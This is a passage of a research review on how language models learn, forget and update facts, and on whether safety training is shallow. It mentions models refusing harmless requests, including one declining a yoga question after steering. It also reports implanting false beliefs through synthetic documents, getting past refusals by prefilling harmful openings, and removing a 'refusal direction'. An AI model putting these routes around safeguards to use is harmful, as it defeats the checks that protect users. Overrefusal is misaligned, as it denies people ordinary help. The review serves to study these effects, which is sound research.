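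The trend ended when the cosine schedule brought the learning rate close to zero. In one run, the model finished with better knowledge of the second-to-last group than of the last one, as one would expect if the final steps were too small. Changing groups many times early on, at a high learning rate, also made later groups harder to learn. Although learning became easier, forgetting became more severe and happened much faster than learning.

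The standard run was also short, at most about a billion tokens, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula implies that a model of this size would start losing plasticity at roughly 136 billion. Their models also became slightly better at learning a new language before they became worse. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a model may gain plasticity for a long time before it loses any.

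### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for why learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones. If fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, training on any unknown facts should do harm. If the model is running out of capacity, the harm should depend on how many facts it learns. If new facts disturb old ones with similar representations, the harm should depend on what the new facts are about.

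The researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were arbitrary codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A third, intermediate kind replaced one or two pieces of a city-like name with pieces of such codes. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the model's representations of each kind of name were to its representations of real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind.

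| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After the model learned a million new facts, its performance on old facts fell by 39 points when the new facts used city-like names, and by no more than about 4 points when they used codes. The model learned every new fact in both cases. Changing the style of the country names made little difference.

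The result for codes is hard to explain if the model was running out of room, since a million codes should have displaced old facts too. It also counts against the idea that the model had picked up a general habit of guessing. The damage grew gradually as the names became more city-like, which would not obviously happen if the model had learned to guess only when it saw a code, as it may have done because codes are so distinctive.

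Dang and colleagues found a similar effect with whole questions. Learning new facts reduced performance by 16.6% on reasoning tasks that used similar words with a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks that asked the same thing in different words. This is unwelcome for developers because real news is mostly about people and places with ordinary names, described in ordinary sentences.

### Two facts with overlapping keys

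Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with the key-value picture of memory. The key is the model's representation of a subject, and training on a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for every subject with an overlapping key:

change for the old subject = change for the new subject × overlap of their keys.

The overlap is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

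Suppose a model has learned that Milan is in Italy, and a developer now teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece. The overlap between the two keys is 0.7. The table shows Greece's score minus Italy's for each place, so the model answers "Greece" when the number is positive. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Milan | Bergadena |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| After training on Bergadena | +0.10 | +0.58 |
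| After a little more training on Milan | −0.20 | +0.37 |

Training raises the number for Bergadena by 1, which raises the number for Milan by 0.7. The model now places Milan in Greece, although no training example mentioned Milan. If the new place had been a code with an overlap of 0.1, Milan's number would have risen only to −0.50, and the model would still have placed Milan in Italy.

Further training on Milan lowers Milan's number by 0.3 and Bergadena's by 0.21, and both answers are then right. The memory had room for both facts from the start. Holding both would be impossible only if the two places had exactly the same key, because their numbers would then always be equal.

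The example also shows why weakly held facts are more vulnerable. If Milan had started at −0.75, it would have survived. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on facts that the model had answered correctly only some of the time fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than for facts it had answered reliably.

For many new facts, their theory predicts that forgetting will increase with the learning rate and with

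S = number of new facts × average squared overlap.

This doesn't work if we use the measured similarities directly as overlaps. A million codes with an average similarity of 0.45 would give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names could not give more than 10,000. Yet the city-like names did more damage. Perhaps all names share some activity that raises their measured similarity without affecting recall. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as a guide to which facts will be damaged most, and don't use it to predict the amount of damage.

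### Self-distillation

If the damage comes from unwanted changes to the model's answers, a developer can penalise those changes directly. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its teacher. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, with

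loss = ordinary training loss + λ × difference from the saved copy's predictions.

The weight λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the training examples, but it also protects facts that are not among them. Old facts overlap with the training examples, so limiting unnecessary changes on the examples also limits them on the old facts.

| Method | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
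|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts, measured from a peak of about 93%, from 15 points to about 2, and it barely reduced learning of the new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights works less well because it depends only on the size of a change, not on whether the change affects an old answer. In a separate test with city-like names, applying the self-distillation penalty only to the saved copy's 76 most likely next tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

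The method also worked on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, where it reduced the loss of old facts from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the model's answers worse. It may work less well for correcting facts than for adding them, because the saved copy's predictions include the outdated answer.

### Replay

An older remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into later training. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replay did not prevent the initial collapse, but it reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, as happened with Milan in the example above.

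Replay can preserve a substantial amount of old knowledge even when it makes up only 10% of the training data, according to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026). The same amount of replay protected old knowledge better when it covered a wider range of facts. *Replay on Demand* (2026) proposes a way to choose replay examples automatically, but notes that the method can protect only knowledge represented in the available data. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its pretraining data. In Qwen models, a public substitute still reduced forgetting, but it gave a less reliable picture of what the models had forgotten.

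Replay also allows larger training steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes models with 6 million parameters that learned English and then Spanish. Without replay, a high learning rate in the Spanish stage made them forget more English, but with replay they could learn Spanish quickly and keep most of their English. This matters for fragile models, which otherwise need slow fine-tuning with small steps.

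Timing still matters with replay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that introducing the new data earlier reduced forgetting, as replay did. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including specialist text in pretraining gave better results than leaving it until later, regardless of the amount of replay. This is evidence that early data helps, but not necessarily because models become rigid by the end of training. A model that sees the text early also has longer to connect it with everything else it learns.

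### Rigidity, fragility or interference

Rigidity explains little of this evidence. Kaplan and colleagues' finished model learned a million new facts, and Zucchet and colleagues' model became better at learning until its learning rate fell too low. But late learning can still be inefficient. Gekhman and colleagues needed up to 50 passes through their data. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models trained further on ordinary documents barely learned facts about rarely mentioned subjects. One model recalled the most facts after three to five passes and then lost them, even as it kept improving at predicting the documents.

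General fragility explains more, since high learning rates in fine-tuning make forgetting worse. But a model that was equally fragile everywhere should have been damaged by a million codes too, not only by a million city-like names. Interference is a selective kind of fragility, in which the damage depends on what the new facts have in common with the old ones, and it fits this contrast best.

It is still unknown whether longer pretraining makes interference worse, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only finished models. It might, if the model comes to rely on fewer memory vectors, as Kim and colleagues' work on knowledge entropy suggests. But longer pretraining could also protect old facts by giving their answers a larger lead over competing answers. Repeating the Bergadena experiment on early and late checkpoints, with the learning-rate decay matched, would help settle the question. Such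 a study could use the 12 models from *LMEnt* (2025), whose pretraining data is labeled with every mention of a person, place or other entity. *LMEnt* lists the plasticity of knowledge during pretraining among its future uses.

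## Why models fall back on outdated facts

A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the new fact. It may also have learned the fact but still give the old answer unless the question explicitly refers to the present. For example, if a country called Velmora moved its capital from Orvane to Tessick, such a model would answer "Orvane" when simply asked for the capital, and "Tessick" only when the question mentions this year. Or the model may be able to state the new fact but not use it. It might name Tessick as the capital but tell visitors to go to Orvane to see the parliament.

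These failures look the same on a simple quiz. Declining plasticity would most directly cause the failure to learn a new fact, but many outdated answers have more to do with the training data, and they often come from models that have learned the new fact.

### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually report a cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model's knowledge of a particular source can be much older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version the model matches best.

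To estimate it, they took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

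Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best matched Wikipedia articles from that month. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the model best matched articles from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes, one of which is failed deduplication. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their software misses copies with trivial differences. In one widely used dataset, two copies of a text survived because their spacing differed. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites survive too. One model still matched Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded the whole Wikipedia site.

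The other cause is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl from 2023 includes article versions going back to 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

A comparison of two versions of the Pythia model supports the volume explanation. The ordinary Pile includes its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and Pythia trained on it matched that month sharply. Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile matched it less sharply and had an earlier effective cutoff. Plasticity has no obvious role, because developers usually shuffle pretraining text rather than putting new versions of an article after old ones.

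However, perplexity mostly reflects how familiar the wording is, and an article's wording can stay the same while a key fact changes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to OLMo 2 7B, whose training data ran to December 2023, and found an effective cutoff of September 2018. It also tested models with openings such as "In 2021 there" to find the year at which the next verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. Across 13 base models, that year was within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average, while the perplexity method was off by 2.7 years. So a model can match old versions of Wikipedia and still place the present roughly correctly.

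Documents seen late in training could shift this sense of the present. The year implied by OLMo 2 7B's verb tenses rose from 2022 to 2024 when its developers switched to a smaller, curated dataset for the second stage of pretraining. The combinations of years and tenses in the data had shifted the same way. Fine-tuning on data with altered years was much less effective, and matched the target year in only one of eight models. The difference could come from the amount of data, the size of the training steps or the coverage. Timing cannot easily explain it, because the second stage of pretraining also came late.

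### Models with more than one cutoff

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) looks for models' cutoffs by asking about the news. Its 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, cover details nobody could have reliably predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. A statistical method then finds the dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

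Some models have one clear cutoff. Grok 3 averaged 1.61 until December 2024 and then dropped sharply. Many others have two.

| Model | Before the first drop | Between the drops | After the second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.25 (to February 2023) | 0.93 (to December 2024) | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.11 (to February 2023) | 0.88 (to May 2024) | 0.13 |

Mixtral 8x22B has three drops. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops correspond to different training stages. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, may have been pretrained on text up to early 2023 and then received a limited update. If so, its weaker knowledge of later events could reflect the update's timing, volume or learning rate. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these causes.

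Their own results give a reason to doubt this interpretation. Of the 35 models they tested, 12 models from nine developers have their first drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same point in the news. They may instead have drawn on similar web data with less text about later events, or the questions may become harder around that date. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no drop at that point.

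Refusals also affect the scores. Models were instructed to admit when they didn't know an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events between its two drops. It may have known some of those answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, but it supplied the correct date when the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023. The model might have guessed, because the press had already discussed a visit by October.

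Reported cutoff dates can be too late or too early. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell in September 2023, well before its declared cutoff of mid-2024. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) lists a cutoff of about May 2025 from the developer's documentation, but also cites an outside audit that estimated July 2025 from the model's behaviour.

### When the old answer is more probable

A model can learn a new fact and still answer with the old one. Suppose a country called Velmora has moved its capital from Orvane to Tessick, and the model's training data contain 8,000 passages that name Orvane as the capital and 2,000 that name Tessick. A model that matched these proportions would give Orvane a probability of 80%, and if it always chose its most probable answer, it would say Orvane every time. If 1,100 of the passages mention a date after the move, and 1,000 of those name Tessick, a question that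 includes such a date would make Tessick about 91% probable. These numbers are invented, and the example does not depend on the model's plasticity.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 8,746 changes of office, such as a company appointing a new chief executive, and wrote a plain question and a dated question for each. A change counted as a conflict if the model preferred the old office-holder on the plain question and the new one on the dated question. They excluded changes where the new name remained very unlikely even when the question included a date.

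Conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining changes. In 61% to 81% of them, the model gave the new name when the question began with a date. This is partly by definition, since a case counted as a conflict only if a date favoured the new name. Hossain and colleagues also copied the model's internal activity at one layer from the dated question into its processing of the undated one, which switched the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The new fact must therefore have been available somewhere in the model, though the copied activity may already have contained the new name.

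This explains only a small share of the outdated preferences in these models. They preferred the old office-holder in 53% to 54% of all changes, close to the rate expected of a model that knew neither name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the confirmed conflicts are about 7% of all changes. Many of the other new facts were probably missing or only weakly learned.

Hossain and colleagues suspect that models fall back on older facts because these appear more often in pretraining text than newer ones, but the researchers did not count appearances or compare checkpoints.

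Further training can change which period a model answers for. *Set the Clock* (2024) reports that Llama 2 tended to answer from earlier years. Fine-tuning it on answers that were correct in 2022 improved its performance on other questions about that year by up to 62% in relative terms. That would be hard to achieve if the model had become too rigid to change which year it answers from.

### Vietnam's new map

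On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards (here including rural communes and townships) with 3,321. The reform changed thousands of facts at once, and official tables give the new location of every old ward. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test 67 models, with places it left unchanged as controls.

The first step was to check which models had learned about the reform. A model passed if at least half of its answers were correct when the question named the reform. At least 20 models passed.

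The main questions give a ward's old address and ask which province it is in. One is about Hòa Hiệp commune in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. The results below concern wards like this one, whose old province merged into one with a different name.

Phan and Nguyen asked each question in three forms: plain, starting with a month and year after the 2025 reorganisation, and starting with a mention of the reorganisation itself. When asked the plain question, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of these wards. The others ranged from 24% for GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, whose standard prompt already includes the date. Eight models gave the new province every time when the question mentioned the reorganisation, and six did when it only gave a date. The two additions worked about equally well for most models,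 but four did noticeably worse with only a date.

| Model | Correct with a date | Correct with the reform named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 65% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 with a date understates its knowledge. In 72% of those answers it named both provinces, starting with the old one, and the scoring counted such answers as wrong.

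Including a date in the question is still the fairer test, because naming the reform can give the answer away. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge check, went from no correct answers to 43% when the question mentioned the reorganisation, probably by guessing a likely neighbour for the merger. When the question included a date, it got at most 8% right.

Naming an abolished district in a question could suggest that the question is about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names, without a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so the original wording seems to have misled them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. When the question left out the old province, 19 of the 20 models still gave the new province alone for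 at most 11% of the wards, so copying from the question doesn't explain the outdated answers.

Some models could state the change but did not apply it. When asked directly what had become of the merged provinces, GPT-6 named the successor of all 29 whose name had changed. But it was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province when asked about a ward in one of those provinces. The models also had gaps in their knowledge. When a question named the reform, GPT-6 gave the new ward for only 40% of renamed wards, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 65%. Knowing about the province mergers does not help with this, because a new ward's name has to be learned separately.

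The volume explanation fits these results well, because decades of Vietnamese text use the old map. Poor coverage may also contribute if the newer text is mostly announcements and seldom uses the new map in ordinary addresses. But Phan and Nguyen did not examine any training data, so neither explanation is certain. Late timing or small training steps could also have kept the new map from becoming the default, even though the models had learned it.

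Newer models do somewhat better. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest did not know about the reform. Seven of the other nine answered at most 10% of the plain questions with only the new province, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so for about half. Training on more text written after the reform could explain this, but these two models also differ from the older ones in many other ways.

### Where the date appears

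Many applications put the current date in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting a date in the question itself, using questions that named only the ward and its old district. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the old province.

| Position of the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt ("today is ...") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
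| Question ("as of ...") | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

A date in the system prompt only states when the conversation is taking place, so the model has to work out that the date matters, whereas a date in the question specifies the time the answer should apply to. Most models failed to work this out without reasoning, and some failed even with it.

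Giving models a tool to look up the date hardly helped. With reasoning off, five of six models never used it unless instructed to. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of questions but still gave the old province each time.

With a date from before the reform (1 January 2025) in the system prompt, all 16 models tested gave only the old province for 80% to 100% of the wards when the question included the full old address. However, 12 of the 16 did so for 89% to 100% of the same questions with no date, so the earlier date could have raised their rates only slightly.

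Adding a date to the question also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly place some wards in a neighbouring province, even though the name of the wards' own province had not changed.

### Measuring depth of belief

Developers can also try to replace a fact deliberately. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply such a change goes by giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, one at a time. In one case, they tried to teach the model that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They define belief as the model treating the new fact like its other knowledge, and they measured the depth of belief in three ways.

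- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in tasks that do not mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial kitchen and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the fact survives scrutiny. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
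- **Internal representation:** whether the model represents the fact as it does true ones. They trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, and applied them to the new fact.

The researchers compared three methods, each starting from a long description of a world in which the fact is true. The prompting method used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude. The direct editing method used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights without ordinary training. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 varied documents that assumed the fact was true (about 20 million tokens), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

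With prompting, the model generalized the fact well but often dropped it when challenged. Direct editing did badly on nearly every measure. With synthetic documents, the model used most of the facts in distant tasks, defended them in debate and represented them much as it represented true ones. In a test on another model, Qwen3-32B, more reasoning hardly weakened its belief in these facts.

### Why direct edits stay shallow

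Direct editing treats a feed-forward layer as a key-value store. To replace Paris with Rome as the capital of France, AlphaEdit uses the model's internal activity at the last token of "France" as the key and changes the weights so that this key retrieves Rome.

This works for a short statement, but a real change has many parts. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence edits. A short sentence, such as one with only the fact that "the amendment" passed with 52% of the vote, does not identify the amendment. Adding the missing details causes a different problem, because the activity at the last token of the subject also reflects the words before it. The edit therefore attaches the new answer to that wording as well as to the subject.

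Writing many more edits for each claim did not consistently help, which suggests that the problem was not too few edits. A better explanation is that each edit changes one association without changing what follows from it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same limitation with the current year. Weight edits designed to change the year implied by a model's verbs barely changed the year it stated when asked.

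### What makes document training work

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out why they worked so well. In one test, they kept the total at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of the original description. The model answered direct questions about as well as it had with the varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. The coverage explanation predicts this result.

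The amount of training text also mattered. Models usually learned the facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones.

The total amount of change to the weights may also matter, as the learning-rate explanation would suggest. When training was limited to a very small set of added weights, one pass through the documents had a much weaker effect, but ten passes restored most of it. However, the experiments did not compare learning rates directly.

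The apparent reliability of a document made little difference. Replacing unknown experts with famous ones did not help. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false had little effect, except on the most absurd facts. If pretraining works the same way, an outdated page on an obscure website may influence a model as much as the current official one, and the stale copies that Cheng and colleagues found would then do more harm.

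None of these experiments compares early and late checkpoints. But the model had already finished pretraining and post-training, so training late does not by itself prevent a deep change to a fact.

### Facts that remain brittle

The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts into four groups by plausibility. To test the internal representations more strictly, they trained classifiers to tell implanted false facts from true statements, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

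| Type of false fact | Example | Result after document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS | Classifiers could not detect any |
| Event before the cutoff | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league | Classifiers missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly survived challenges, but classifiers detected it |
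| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge, and classifiers detected it |

The gravity example shows how inconsistent a brittle belief can be. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as an error when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted success well, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures. This fits the volume explanation, since pretraining text contains an enormous amount of evidence against an inverse cube law and very little about one golfer's decision. More documents did help with the obvious falsehoods. But these falsehoods also conflict with much else that the model has learned, so the number of opposing passages may not be the only obstacle. Plasticity cannot explain the contrast, since the same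 finished model learned the more plausible facts.

A developer correcting a real error has an advantage, because a true correction should not conflict with the rest of the model's knowledge. Most news, like the golfer's decision, conflicts with far less of that knowledge than a new law of gravity would. Vietnam's reform is harder because the old map appears in so many ordinary addresses. Phan and Nguyen leave open whether fine-tuning or editing could change which map a model uses by default. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest trying many kinds of documents that use the new map consistently, not just announcements of the change.

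Like other fine-tuning, training on synthetic documents damages a model's knowledge of old facts. Models trained only on these documents also sometimes mentioned the new fact in unrelated conversations. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special marker that the model did not learn to produce.

The method also needs a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on facts it had not seen. They counted an answer only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted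 rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

When challenged, the model gave up these facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact. Even so, late training had changed how it used information in its prompt. Similar training might teach a model to apply the date in its system prompt, but Sutradhar and Roger did not test this.

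## Does safety training change representations or only how they are used?

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but this can mean four different things: that the training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, changes only a few weights, creates no new representations, or is easy to reverse.

| Sense of "shallow" | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Few output tokens affected | How far the trained model's predictions differ from the base model's at each position in an answer |
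| Few weights changed | How small a part of the network accounts for the new behaviour |
| No new representations | Whether the base model already has the patterns of activity behind the new behaviour |
| Easy reversal | How little further training brings the old behaviour back |

A change can be shallow in how many weights it involves but deep in how much of the output it affects, or the reverse. Adding one fixed vector to a model's activations takes only a few thousand weights but can alter every token the model writes. Ordinary fine-tuning moves almost every weight slightly but may change only how answers begin.

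The four senses also suggest different problems. A rigid model should be slow to form new representations. A model that loses its safety training within a few steps is still easy to change, so easy reversal is hard to reconcile with rigidity.

### The wrapper experiments

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early case that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small transformers and artificial tasks, so they knew what each model had learned. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b" in strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get every answer right by counting each "a" and adding one.

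Fine-tuning the model at a low learning rate to count "b" instead of "a" appears to have left its ability to count "a" in place and added a small part that changed its answer. Jain and colleagues call this added part a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons after fine-tuning made the model better at counting "a" again and worse at counting "b". A simple classifier could also read the number of "a"s from the model's activity, although the model no longer gave that number as its answer.

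They found something similar in models that write short stories. They pretrained a model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, and then trained it to write them again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model pretrained on stories without twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another model, for one of their fine-tuning methods.

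| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike before retraining, but the one that had once learned to write twists recovered the behaviour much faster, so fine-tuning had suppressed it without removing the ability.

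The counting experiment is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because its data did not cover cases where a shortcut failed. Adding one always gave the right answer, so the model could succeed without learning to count "b". It learned the intended task when the shortcut sometimes failed and pretraining had included enough practice with "b".

The learning rate mattered too. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the higher rate could change the model's attention patterns when the data contained no shortcut. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used proportionally higher rates, between a sixth and about a quarter of the peak pretraining rate. Its reinforcement learning used about one three-hundredth of that peak, so it may be more likely to produce wrappers.

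### The first few tokens of an answer

The best-known evidence that safety training is shallow concerns the model's output. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they compared the predictions of a chat model with those of its base model, using

difference = sum over possible next tokens of p(chat) × log(p(chat) ÷ p(base)).

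The difference is zero when the two models make the same predictions. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was much larger in the first few tokens than in later ones.

A change at the start can make harmful answers rare by itself, because

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose the base model has a 0.9 probability of starting with a harmful opening and a 0.9 probability of continuing harmfully after one, so it gives a harmful answer 81% of the time. If training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, harmful answers almost disappear. But if anything causes the model to start with a harmful opening, it still continues harmfully 90% of the time.

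Real models behaved somewhat like this. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had been started for them. When the chat models' answers began with harmful text, the models continued with harmful content more than half the time.

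Qi and colleagues argue that safety training gives models little signal to refuse once an answer has opened harmfully. People who write example answers rarely start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own answers nearly always open with a refusal, there are few harmful openings to penalise. The signal would be just as weak for a perfectly plastic model.

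Better safety data helped even in a finished model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. In half of the safety training, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text, followed by a refusal. When they started the model's answers with 40 tokens of harmful text, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0% before the fine-tuning. Its score on ordinary instructions fell only slightly. The original safety training had been shallow because its examples did not cover recovery from a harmful start.

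The concentration in early tokens also appears outside safety. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on general chat requests. They replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with those of its base model and measured how much its predictions changed. The change was more than three times as large near the start of an answer as across whole answers. Later in an answer, either model can probably predict much of what comes next from the text already written.

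### Stronger suppression throughout the answer

A newer method affects much more of the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order of the examples in preference tuning. Like standard preference tuning, their method raises the probability of a safe answer relative to an unsafe one, measured against a reference copy of the model. They ranked the pairs of answers by difficulty, treating a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer was already closer to the safe one. Training ran in three stages, from easy to hard, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. The model at the end of each stage became the reference for the next.

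To see how far into an answer the effect reached, they measured

suppression = log p(token before safety training) − log p(token after safety training)

for each token of 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard preference tuning and 9.0 with the curriculum. With natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

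Total suppression rose about threefold, roughly as much as suppression at positions 20 to 100, so the curriculum mainly made the effect stronger everywhere. These figures do not show that the effect moved deeper into the answer. The unsafe answers were also the kind that preference tuning directly makes less likely.

Tests in which the answer began with harmful text are more independent. Compared with standard tuning, the curriculum cut the rate of harmful continuations from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% for LLaMA-3-8B. Even with the curriculum, both models often failed to recover.

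This change extended deep into the response's tokens, although Kumar and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. For LLaMA-3-8B, these matrices contain about 6.8 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. However, they started from chat models whose safety behaviour others had removed, not from true base models. These chat models may retain much of their original safety training, which could make refusals easier to relearn.

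### The refusal direction

A small change to the weights might be enough if the base model already represents what safety training needs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a representation in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each, they computed

refusal direction = mean activity on harmful requests − mean activity on harmless requests.

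They did this at several layers and token positions and kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusals. When they removed that direction from the models' activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues checked whether safety training had created the refusal direction. They ran harmful and harmless requests through four chat models and the corresponding base models, and measured how similar each model's activations were to the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models too, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Base models do not normally refuse requests, so the researchers conclude that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

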